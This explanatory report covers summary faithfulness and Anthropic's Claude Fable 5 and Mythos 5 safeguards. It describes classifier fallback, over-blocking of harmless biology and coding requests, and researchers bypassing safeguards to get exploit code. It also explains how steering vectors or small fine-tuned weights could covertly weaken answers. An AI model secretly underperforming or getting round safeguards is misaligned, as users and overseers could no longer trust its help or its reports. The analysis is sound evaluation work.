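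Summaries can be unfaithful even when FaithGap is near zero, because errors that affect the confirming and opposing versions about equally cancel out. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 after DPO silently reversed 6.2% of the confirming subjective documents and 5.2% of the opposing ones.

The subjective group is also an imperfect test of what happens when a model has no firm belief. It includes a document claiming that slavery gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection, paired with one that calls slavery brutal, and most models presumably have a firm view on that. Nearly all the safety items are both false and objectionable, so the subjective items can't show which property causes the unfaithfulness. A better control would include claims that are true but sound offensive or dangerous.

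### What an instruction to be faithful does

The simplest remedy is to ask for a faithful summary. Zahraei and colleagues gave 15 of the models a prompt telling them to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. Faithfulness on opposing documents improved by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 78.6% faithful to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%, so these two models can report nearly all the claims they had been altering. Part of the problem for them may be that a plain request for a summary doesn't make clear whether the user wants the source's view or the truth.

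Other models improved less or got worse. Claude Sonnet reached only 75.5%. The paper counts five models that the prompt made worse, though one of their scores did not change. Gemma 3 12B lost the most, 6.6 points. Under the standard prompt, it had often reported a stereotype accurately and added a separate note that the stereotype was wrong, which counts as faithful. The new prompt forbade such notes. The model then altered or refused more of the claims rather than reporting them without comment, and the share of its stereotype summaries that were faithful fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

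Retraining had a more direct effect. The researchers repeated the DPO stage for the smaller Tulu 3 model with 1,119 pairs of summaries, marking the faithful one in each pair as better. This halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not run safety tests on the retrained model, so they can't tell whether it also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

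## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards

OpenAI's safe completions come from the model the user chose, which is trained to leave some content out. For the model it released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on separate classifiers that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. The difference between the two versions' scores shows how much the safeguards affect results, but at launch independent testers had access only to Fable 5.

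### Who gets which version

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic put that model's successor on general sale as Fable 5 and provided it as Mythos 5 to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Both versions cost the same per token.

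Mythos 5 still has safeguards. Anthropic announced at launch that Glasswing partners would get it with the cyber safeguards lifted, while selected biologists would get a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber ones in place. Both versions are also trained to refuse some requests. A Mythos 5 score is therefore a better guide to what the weights can do than a Fable 5 score, but it isn't the score of a helpful-only model.

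The main argument for this arrangement is that it allowed an earlier release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Lawyers and accountants got the new model in the meantime, while biologists and security engineers paid the same price for a model they mostly couldn't use in their own work.

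### From classifier to fallback

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and some frontier AI development. The safeguard for frontier AI development was at first invisible to users. The classifiers check both the request and the model's output, so they can stop an answer partway through.

Suppose the gene therapy student uses the Claude app to ask Fable 5 the question about the viral shell, and a classifier flags it as virology. The app then runs the question on an Opus model instead (Claude Opus 4.8 in June), shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer.

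Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not work, because the original question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a paper the student uploaded could cause a switch even if the question was harmless. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

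Suppose a security engineer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asks for a working attack on her own company's software to prove that a flaw needs fixing. This request also goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may refuse it. If Opus helps, the engineer gets help from a model that Anthropic reports is far worse than Mythos 5 at developing such attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer. A test program that collected only the answers would have credited Opus's work to Fable 5.

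If the engineer's company uses the API instead, a blocked question doesn't go to Opus unless the company has set up fallback. The API reports the block with a code that normally means success, so software that checks only for error codes could easily mistake the block for an empty answer. The same question to "Fable 5" can produce an Opus answer in the app and no answer through the API.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also charging users for Fable 5 requests that a biology classifier blocked before the model had written anything, and charging separately for the Opus answer. Anthropic says it charges for these blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for flagged cybersecurity requests that are blocked before any output.

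### How often the classifiers caught harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. It says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The 5% figure includes fallbacks on both harmless and harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers were wrong.

There is good evidence that the classifiers were often wrong, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to be surer of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch it intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first week, a journalist's question "What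 is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the new classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

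It isn't clear that this extra blocking kept much from attackers. Anthropic had tested several other models on the single exploit from the Amazon report, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which could also do the task. Anthropic argues that with a wide margin, a minor jailbreak exposes only low-risk behaviour, and what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 seems to fit that description.

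Later updates reduced the blocking:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reduction Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, with new cyber safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

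Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the last of these versions on 9 November. The 55% reduction comes from early testing on the Claude website, Claude Code and the Cowork app. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* breaks it down into about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks, and also reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. The test didn't include the API, so API users may not see the same reduction.

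All three figures are relative, so nobody can tell how many blocks remain without the starting rates. They also combine changes in policy with changes in the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer "false positives", partly because users may now look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously blocked much of that work on purpose, so allowing it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

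The description of the biology figure changed too. In August, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. In September, it reported that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September claim is narrower, and a working biologist would learn much less from it.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

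### Why a rate per session says little to a biologist

An average over all sessions depends mostly on what most people use the model for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of sessions involve biology research and that 90% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 3% of all other sessions. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.03 \approx 0.039$$

or about 3.9%. Anthropic could truthfully report "under 5%" while nine in ten of a biologist's sessions ended up with Opus. The real figure for biologists may have been even higher at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

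The later reductions have the same weakness. Taken at face value, the August and November cuts together leave about 9% of the original biology blocks (0.15 × 0.60). Most of the benefit seems to have gone to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

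Counting by session also hides how often the classifiers fire, since a session with one flag counts the same as a session with fifty. Even one flag can move the rest of the conversation to Opus. Long automated tasks give the classifiers many more chances to fire. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a flag, a 300-step task would have a 26% chance of at least one. A programmer who runs such tasks all day could meet far more fallbacks than someone who asks short questions, even if both work on equally harmless things.

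The useful figure for a biologist would be the share of ordinary biology requests that reach Fable 5, broken down by subject. The closest information Anthropic provides is a list of the subjects on which requests still fall back.

### What counts as Fable 5's score

Outside evaluators had to decide which model's output they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to isolate Fable 5, from "practical" ones, which include the refusals and fallbacks that users experience.

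Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag and $a$ the share of the other tasks that the main model solves. On the flagged tasks, the main model would solve a share $a_f$ if it were allowed to try, and the fallback solves a share $b$. There are then three possible scores:

$$S_{\text{no safeguards}} = (1-f)a + f a_f$$

$$S_{\text{fallback}} = (1-f)a + f b$$

$$S_{\text{blocks fail}} = (1-f)a$$

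The same weights can have three different scores on the same test, depending on whether safeguards are on and how the evaluator counts blocked tasks. For example, a model might solve 80% of tasks of every kind, with classifiers that flag 8% of the tasks and a fallback that solves half of those. Without safeguards, the model scores 80%. With fallback, the model earns 73.6 points by solving 80% of the unflagged tasks, and the fallback adds 4, for a total of 77.6%. If the evaluator counts every block as a failure, the score is 73.6%.

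An evaluator could also drop the flagged tasks and score the rest. In this example that gives 80%, the correct figure for the model without safeguards, but only because flagged and unflagged tasks are equally hard for it. An outsider can't check this, since the model never attempts the flagged tasks. Its score without safeguards could be anywhere from 73.6%, if it would have failed all of them, to 81.6%, if it would have solved them all. The outsider can establish only that range, which widens as the classifiers flag more tasks.

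### What the evaluators chose

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index of ten tests, gave Fable 5 a practical score that included answers from Opus 4.8. About 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, fell back to Opus. The score was 64.9, the highest on the index.

Vals AI published two sets of results, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, separated out the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. The table's figures are percentages, except Artificial Analysis's index score.

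| Test | With fallback answers | Blocks count as failures | Tasks Fable 5 completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 | Not given | Not given |
| Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), run by Vals AI | 93.18 | 55.56 | Not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0 | Not given | 22.8 |

The choice barely affects the overall Vals Index, but on GPQA Diamond it moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If both GPQA scores come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, which is about two-fifths of the correct answers behind Fable 5's 93%. The 55.56% score is no better as a measure of Fable 5's knowledge, because it counts every question Fable 5 never got to answer as wrong. It is useful to a customer who has not set up fallback and wants to know how many science questions will get a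 correct answer.

Agents' Last Exam has the most informative design, because it also compares Fable 5 with other models on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well ahead of the 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, where Opus did some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. This comparison still can't show how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks. The evaluators also said that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but weighting the two pass rates accordingly gives about 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%, so the figures probably don't all cover the same tasks.

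Some evaluators couldn't test the model at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles with secret questions, declined to test it because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is too strong for subjects the classifiers rarely touch, such as those that dominate the Vals Index, where the possible error is small. The paper also correctly notes that what a practical score measures can change, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's classifiers in July and August without changing the model's name, and the fallback for biology moved from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A practical score therefore needs a date and the name of the fallback model.

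Users can also misread such changes. When Fable 5 returned in July, many complained that it had become less intelligent. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts how the testing group BridgeBench reran its tests and traced the drop to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus. Outside testers can't inspect the weights, but Anthropic also says that the underlying model is the same. Notices in the app evidently didn't stop these users from blaming the model.

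### Anthropic's own comparison

Anthropic can run the comparison that outsiders can't, and in September it published scores for both versions of the 5.1 model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of automated computer work. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In the notation above, the gap is $f(a_f - b)$, so it could come from the fallback doing much worse on a few tasks or slightly worse on many.

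In a note quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. According to paddo, none of the 66 tasks is about cybersecurity. If so, the whole loss comes from over-blocking. But the size of the loss is less certain than paddo suggests, because each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for a good part of the five-point gap.

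The same table uses two scoring rules for tasks where the safeguards intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero on those tasks, as did Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On the other tests, an Opus model completed the flagged tasks. Anthropic explains this in a note below the table and warns that the interventions probably lowered the scores. But a reader who compares rows without reading the note could easily mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in ability.

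These scores are a fair guide to what a buyer of Fable 5.1 would get. Assessing the danger of stolen weights would require scores for Mythos 5.1, which the table gives for only one test. Even those scores would not reveal limits that Anthropic trained into the weights both versions share, as it did with version 5.2.

### The same problem in safety tests

A block lowers a model's score in a capability test and raises it in a safety test. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages, covering 335 kinds of risk drawn from government and company policies. Another model graded each response, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

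GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but API moderation blocked every prompt before it reached the models, so these scores do not show how the models behave. The other 12 scores, which ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, reflect the models' own responses and are therefore not comparable with the first two.

The perfect scores are still reassuring about what people can obtain through those APIs with prompts like these, but they don't show how either model would respond to a harmful prompt that the filter missed. A service that blocked every request, even harmless ones, would also score 1.00 on this test, and Naphade and colleagues didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests.

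The filter in front of Opus 4.8 blocked all the prompts, which covered academic cheating and defamation as well as weapons. This breadth is suspicious because Anthropic's description of Fable 5's new classifiers doesn't cover subjects like cheating and defamation. It would help to know which filter blocked the prompts and whether it also applies to customers who reach Opus 4.8 by another route.

Fallback can also lower a safety score, because a second model may answer a request that the first would have refused. Anthropic ran its attack tests of Fable 5.1 with fallback on, and paddo quotes the results from the system card. In one test, with a strong automated attacker, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from that model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers given by Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks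 scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

The classifiers had already selected the most suspicious requests for the weaker model, so this doesn't prove that it is much easier to attack. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give both models the same requests with the classifiers off. But a customer who builds on Fable 5.1 with fallback enabled is exposed to attacks on either model, and a safety score for Mythos 5.1 alone would understate that risk.

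## The hidden limits on AI development requests in Claude Fable 5

At first, Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with requests about building advanced AI models, and nothing in its answers showed this. By contrast, users could find out when its classifiers blocked a question about biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic had written the hidden limits into its launch policy, then apologised for them a day later.

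### From 9 to 11 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Section 1.5 of the system card described new limits on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model in training), distributed training infrastructure (the systems that spread training over many chips) and the design of those chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original passage in full. In that passage, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

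Anthropic's launch post did not mention these limits. It listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered, and promised to tell users whenever a classifier caused a fallback. Anthropic also claimed that Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which included the silently limited sessions.

Researchers noticed the passage in the card within hours, and many were furious. Anthropic reversed the policy on Wednesday 10 June, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller statement, in which Anthropic apologised, called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week".

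On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card with a list of changes. Section 1.5 now describes a visible fallback. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate and the methods it had named for weakening the answers, and added a statement that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the first version of the safeguard. The footnote came from an assessment of the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers, and the safeguard deliberately did something close to that. The list of changes records the deletion but doesn't reproduce the footnote.

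### How to make a model worse at one kind of task

Anthropic first needed some way to detect the requests it wanted to limit. It then named three kinds of intervention.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. A program between the user and the model could rewrite the question or add an instruction to keep any advice about training systems general. The user would see only the original question and the answer.

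Steering vectors change the model's activations, the internal signals that at each layer form a long list of numbers, $h$. Researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. If $v$ is the resulting vector, the developer can replace $h$ with

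$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

while the model is writing its answer. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. If $v$ represented expertise in chip design, a negative $\alpha$ might produce a vaguer or less skilful answer.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. In a common version, the developer adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices:

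$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers, while a $B$ with 16 columns and an $A$ with 16 rows together contain only 320,000, or about 0.3% as many. The developer can train $B$ and $A$ to weaken the model's answers on one subject and have the server add them only for flagged requests, so two models of different skill could answer under the same name.

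Anthropic wrote that it would use "methods such as" these, so it isn't clear which ones it used. All three would hide the capability without removing it.

In the revised card's chapter on model welfare, Anthropic (2026) reports that early prototypes of the interventions caused repeated reasoning failures and signs that it treated as apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked those signs and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard. Whether or not a model can be distressed, the prototypes show that weakening one skill can visibly disrupt a model's reasoning, so the interventions weren't easy to hide.

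### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic said it was worried because recent models can speed up the development of new ones. It did not want to help other companies build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit also restrains people who would ignore those terms.

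These reasons explain why Anthropic set a limit, but not why it kept the limit secret. It explained the secrecy only when it apologised. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Visible safeguards could have to block more requests than hidden ones. Suppose a classifier flags only questions about training on thousands of chips. If a notice appears, a rival laboratory can change "thousands" to "dozens", ask again, and adapt the advice to the larger scale. Anthropic would then have to block questions about dozens of chips too, many of which come from students and small companies. Without a notice, the laboratory doesn't know to reword its question, so the classifier can stay narrow. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*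 cites an automated attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that exploits this kind of feedback by repeatedly altering a prompt according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag it.

Later events partly support Anthropic's argument. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the company's warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

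But the extra false positives may not have lasted. By September, Anthropic counted frontier LLM development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It was comparing only its own categories, so the rate could still be higher than under the hidden version. Even so, within about three months Anthropic had a visible safeguard that it considered fairly precise.

Secrecy also protects less against a large laboratory than against someone who asks once. The laboratory could write the same training problem in two ways, one plain and one disguised, and run each ten times. If limited requests fail 80% of the time and others 20%, it should see about eight failures with the plain wording and two with the disguised one. This works only if the detector misses the disguised version, because otherwise the laboratory has no unrestricted results for comparison. One commenter on the essay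 similarly argued that an outsider who has never seen the model's full ability may not recognise a reduced version of it.

The essay asks why Anthropic didn't also use silence against hackers if silence resists attack so well. Anthropic's statement suggests an answer. The company had visible safeguards ready for cybersecurity and biology, but a robust one for AI development would have taken longer. If that is right, Anthropic chose secrecy largely to meet its launch date, and the added security was a side benefit.

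### What the limit did to test results

Evaluators can count visible fallbacks and work out a range for the main model's score, but they can't do this with a hidden limit because they can't tell which tasks it affected.

The limit would distort tests of AI research skill most, because they contain the most restricted requests. Safety researchers use these tests to judge whether a model could speed up AI development. An outside tester might have found Fable 5 mediocre at building training systems and concluded that there was little to worry about, even though Anthropic had introduced the limit because it thought there was reason to worry.

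### How often a bad answer would be the limit's fault

People using Fable 5 for their own work had a similar problem with each disappointing answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic limits 1% of a researcher's requests, and that limited requests fail 80% of the time and ordinary ones 20%. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are limited, and 80 of those fail. Of the other 9,900, 1,980 fail. The chance that a given failure came from a limited request is therefore

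$$P(\text{limited} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{80}{80 + 1{,}980} \approx 3.9\%$$

or about 4%. The chance that the limit actually caused the failure is nearer 3%, since a quarter of those 80 requests would have failed anyway. A researcher who blames Anthropic for a bad answer is wrong about 24 times out of 25 or more.

The researcher still can't dismiss the possibility, because a failed answer doesn't show which group it belongs to. Trying again strengthens the suspicion. The next table uses the same failure rates and varies the share of requests that Anthropic limits.

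| Share of the user's requests limited | Chance that one failed request was limited | Chance after three failures in a row on the same request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 30% | 63% | 96% |

The first row uses Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, so it describes an average customer. The last row describes what an affected organisation might have faced. If 0.03% of traffic was limited, and all the limited traffic came from 0.1% of organisations with average usage, about 30% of those organisations' requests were limited. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

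The last column assumes that ordinary failures are independent. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on a hard question for ordinary reasons, so three failures are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Users also didn't know how hard their question was for the unrestricted model, or which row of the table applied to them. If limited requests had carried a notice, users would have known whether the limits could explain a failure.

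### Suspicion and wasted money

Many more people had reason to wonder whether the limit affected them than were actually affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations with many friends in AI safety research in the first 24 hours. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. This was a small group talking in the middle of a controversy, but their uncertainty was reasonable, because training models to be safer or studying how they work inside often involves the same code and equipment as developing them. Some users also already had little trust, since, according to Goldman, developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic's quiet changes to Claude Code had made it worse.

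By hiding the limits, the developer also loses complaints it could use to make the classifier more precise. The essay's author feared that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without anyone outside noticing. Users might notice the model getting worse, but they could easily mistake this for an ordinary fault.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes another worry, that researchers had spent money on a model that wasn't doing what they expected. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models. Users whose requests triggered the limit paid this higher price for deliberately reduced help, and nothing prompted them to try a different model. Poor advice about a training system could cost far more than the tokens, because a badly configured run wastes expensive chip time.

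Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". That goes further than Anthropic's description, which was of less effective help, not planted errors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also treats active sabotage as an uncharitable reading. But a user with a bug in their training code could not rule it out. The essay compares the situation to one that safety researchers study, in which a model appears to help while secretly holding back. Here the developer was responsible, and the model didn't need bad aims of its own.

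### A safety measure that also hinders competitors

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to filter biology and cybersecurity requests openly, even if the filters were annoying. But the hidden limit looked to him far more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead, and he asked why the company didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

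The safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a company that fears reckless competitors and one that just wants fewer competitors would both restrict help with training infrastructure. In Anthropic's favour, it had published its concern about accelerating other developers in a risk report in February, months before this launch. But its original description of the limit made no exception for developers with good safeguards. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, now defines the restricted category, without mentioning safety, as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

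Even someone who fully accepts Anthropic's safety concern could object to the secrecy. Lambert objected to the hidden limit partly for this reason, since he thought a model that becomes less intelligent without notice was misaligned by definition.

### What replaced the hidden limit

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests now fall back with a notice, as biology and cybersecurity requests do, and the API labels these refusals "frontier_llm". Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Fortune reported that the company would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because of its terms of service.

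The restriction was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes it as covering a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The page names the Opus models that take over biology and cybersecurity requests, but not the model that takes over these AI development requests. The developer guide says that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger a refusal.

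As with biology, users pay for these refusals even when the block comes before any output, so the complaint about paying for withheld help is still partly valid, although users now know what happened and can stop. Automated software needs to check which model each response names. After a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, and those responses lack the usual marker for a change of model.

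In its statement, Anthropic did not offer to identify the answers it had already limited, so a team that had used Fable 5 for training infrastructure during the launch would still have had to guess which results to redo. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but wrote that the change did not fully address the broken trust.

### Whether publication in the system card counts as telling users

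Some press coverage made the policy look more secret than it was. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) reported that researchers had "discovered hidden restrictions", but the researchers had read about them in Anthropic's own document on launch day. Anthropic also did not hide the rerouting of cybersecurity and biology requests, which Goldman correctly distinguished from the AI development limit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* understated the policy by writing that Anthropic "had planned" to degrade the answers. Anthropic's revised card refers to the version it launched, so the limit had already taken effect.

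Goldman describes the disclosure as "buried" in a 319-page document, which is slightly unfair. In the revised card, the section on new safeguards begins on page 13, in the introduction. The original wording was blunt, and gave the purpose of the limit, examples of what it covered and an estimate of how many requests it would affect. This was a real disclosure to researchers, journalists and regulators, who learned about the limit from the card and would have had great difficulty detecting something that affected 0.03% of traffic by comparing answers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. People were able to object to the policy because Anthropic disclosed it when it could have kept quiet.

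But disclosure in the system card did not amount to telling users, because few customers read a system card before asking a question. Those who read the launch post instead would have got the wrong impression.

Even a customer who read page 13 of the system card would have learned only that Anthropic weakened some answers, not whether it had weakened theirs. The same system card describes a similar problem with personas. Anthropic's published rules allow a business to give Claude a different name and persona, and Anthropic argues that this isn't deceptive because the rules are public. When asked about the rules, Mythos 5 often criticised that argument, on the grounds that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person" and most users haven't read the rules. The objection applies at least as strongly to a hidden reduction in quality, since a false name does not by itself make an answer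 worse.

Anthropic could have told customers that the limit had affected them without giving attackers an immediate signal. For example, it could have told each organisation a few weeks later how many of its requests had triggered the limit, and on which days. An attacker would learn little from these delayed counts about which wording to change, but a researcher could use them to decide which experiments to rerun.

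## Claude Fable 5.2, trained to do less AI research

After the dispute in June, Anthropic used a classifier to restrict help with frontier AI development, and users see a notice when it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it disclosed a further limit that it had trained into the models. This limit is part of the weights, so no notice can appear when it takes effect. It also affects the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.2, because both models share the same weights.

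### What Anthropic held back and what it meant to keep

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development. One is optimising accelerator kernels, the small low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on AI chips. Faster kernels allow more training on the same chips. Another is improving language model architectures, the arrangement of calculations inside a model. A better architecture can produce a more capable model from the same data and computing budget.

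Anthropic says the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately held these skills at that level. The choice makes sense if the aim is to avoid helping other developers. They could already buy Opus 5.5, so a new model that is no better at kernels and architectures gives them little extra help.

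Anthropic also says the change left related skills such as agentic coding unaffected. In agentic coding, a model completes a software task on its own, running commands and correcting its mistakes. Neither news report names the tests behind these two claims, but the second can be roughly checked against Anthropic's published scores. The table combines percentages from Mynavi News, The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* and the blogger thezvi.

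| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Not given | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Not given | 58 | 60 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Not given | 58.7 | 74.6 |
| ProgramBench | 87.6 | 91.2 | 85.6 |

Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on five of the six tests, so the limit did not cause a broad loss of coding skill. It may still have had some cost. Let $R$ be the released model's score on a test, and $U$ the score it would have had without the limit. The cost of the limit is

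$$C = U - R$$

The table can't show whether the limit lowered Fable 5.2's score, because it compares $R$ only with the scores of other models. Fable 5.2 could beat Opus 5.5 by seven points even if the limit had lowered its score by five. Measuring the effect would require a version of the same model trained without the limit.

The ProgramBench score is lower than both earlier models' scores, which could be a side effect of the limit. But thezvi also lists small drops on two medical tests, which are far from AI research, and reports that the system card attributes one of them to noise. Some scores evidently fall between versions for reasons unrelated to the limit.

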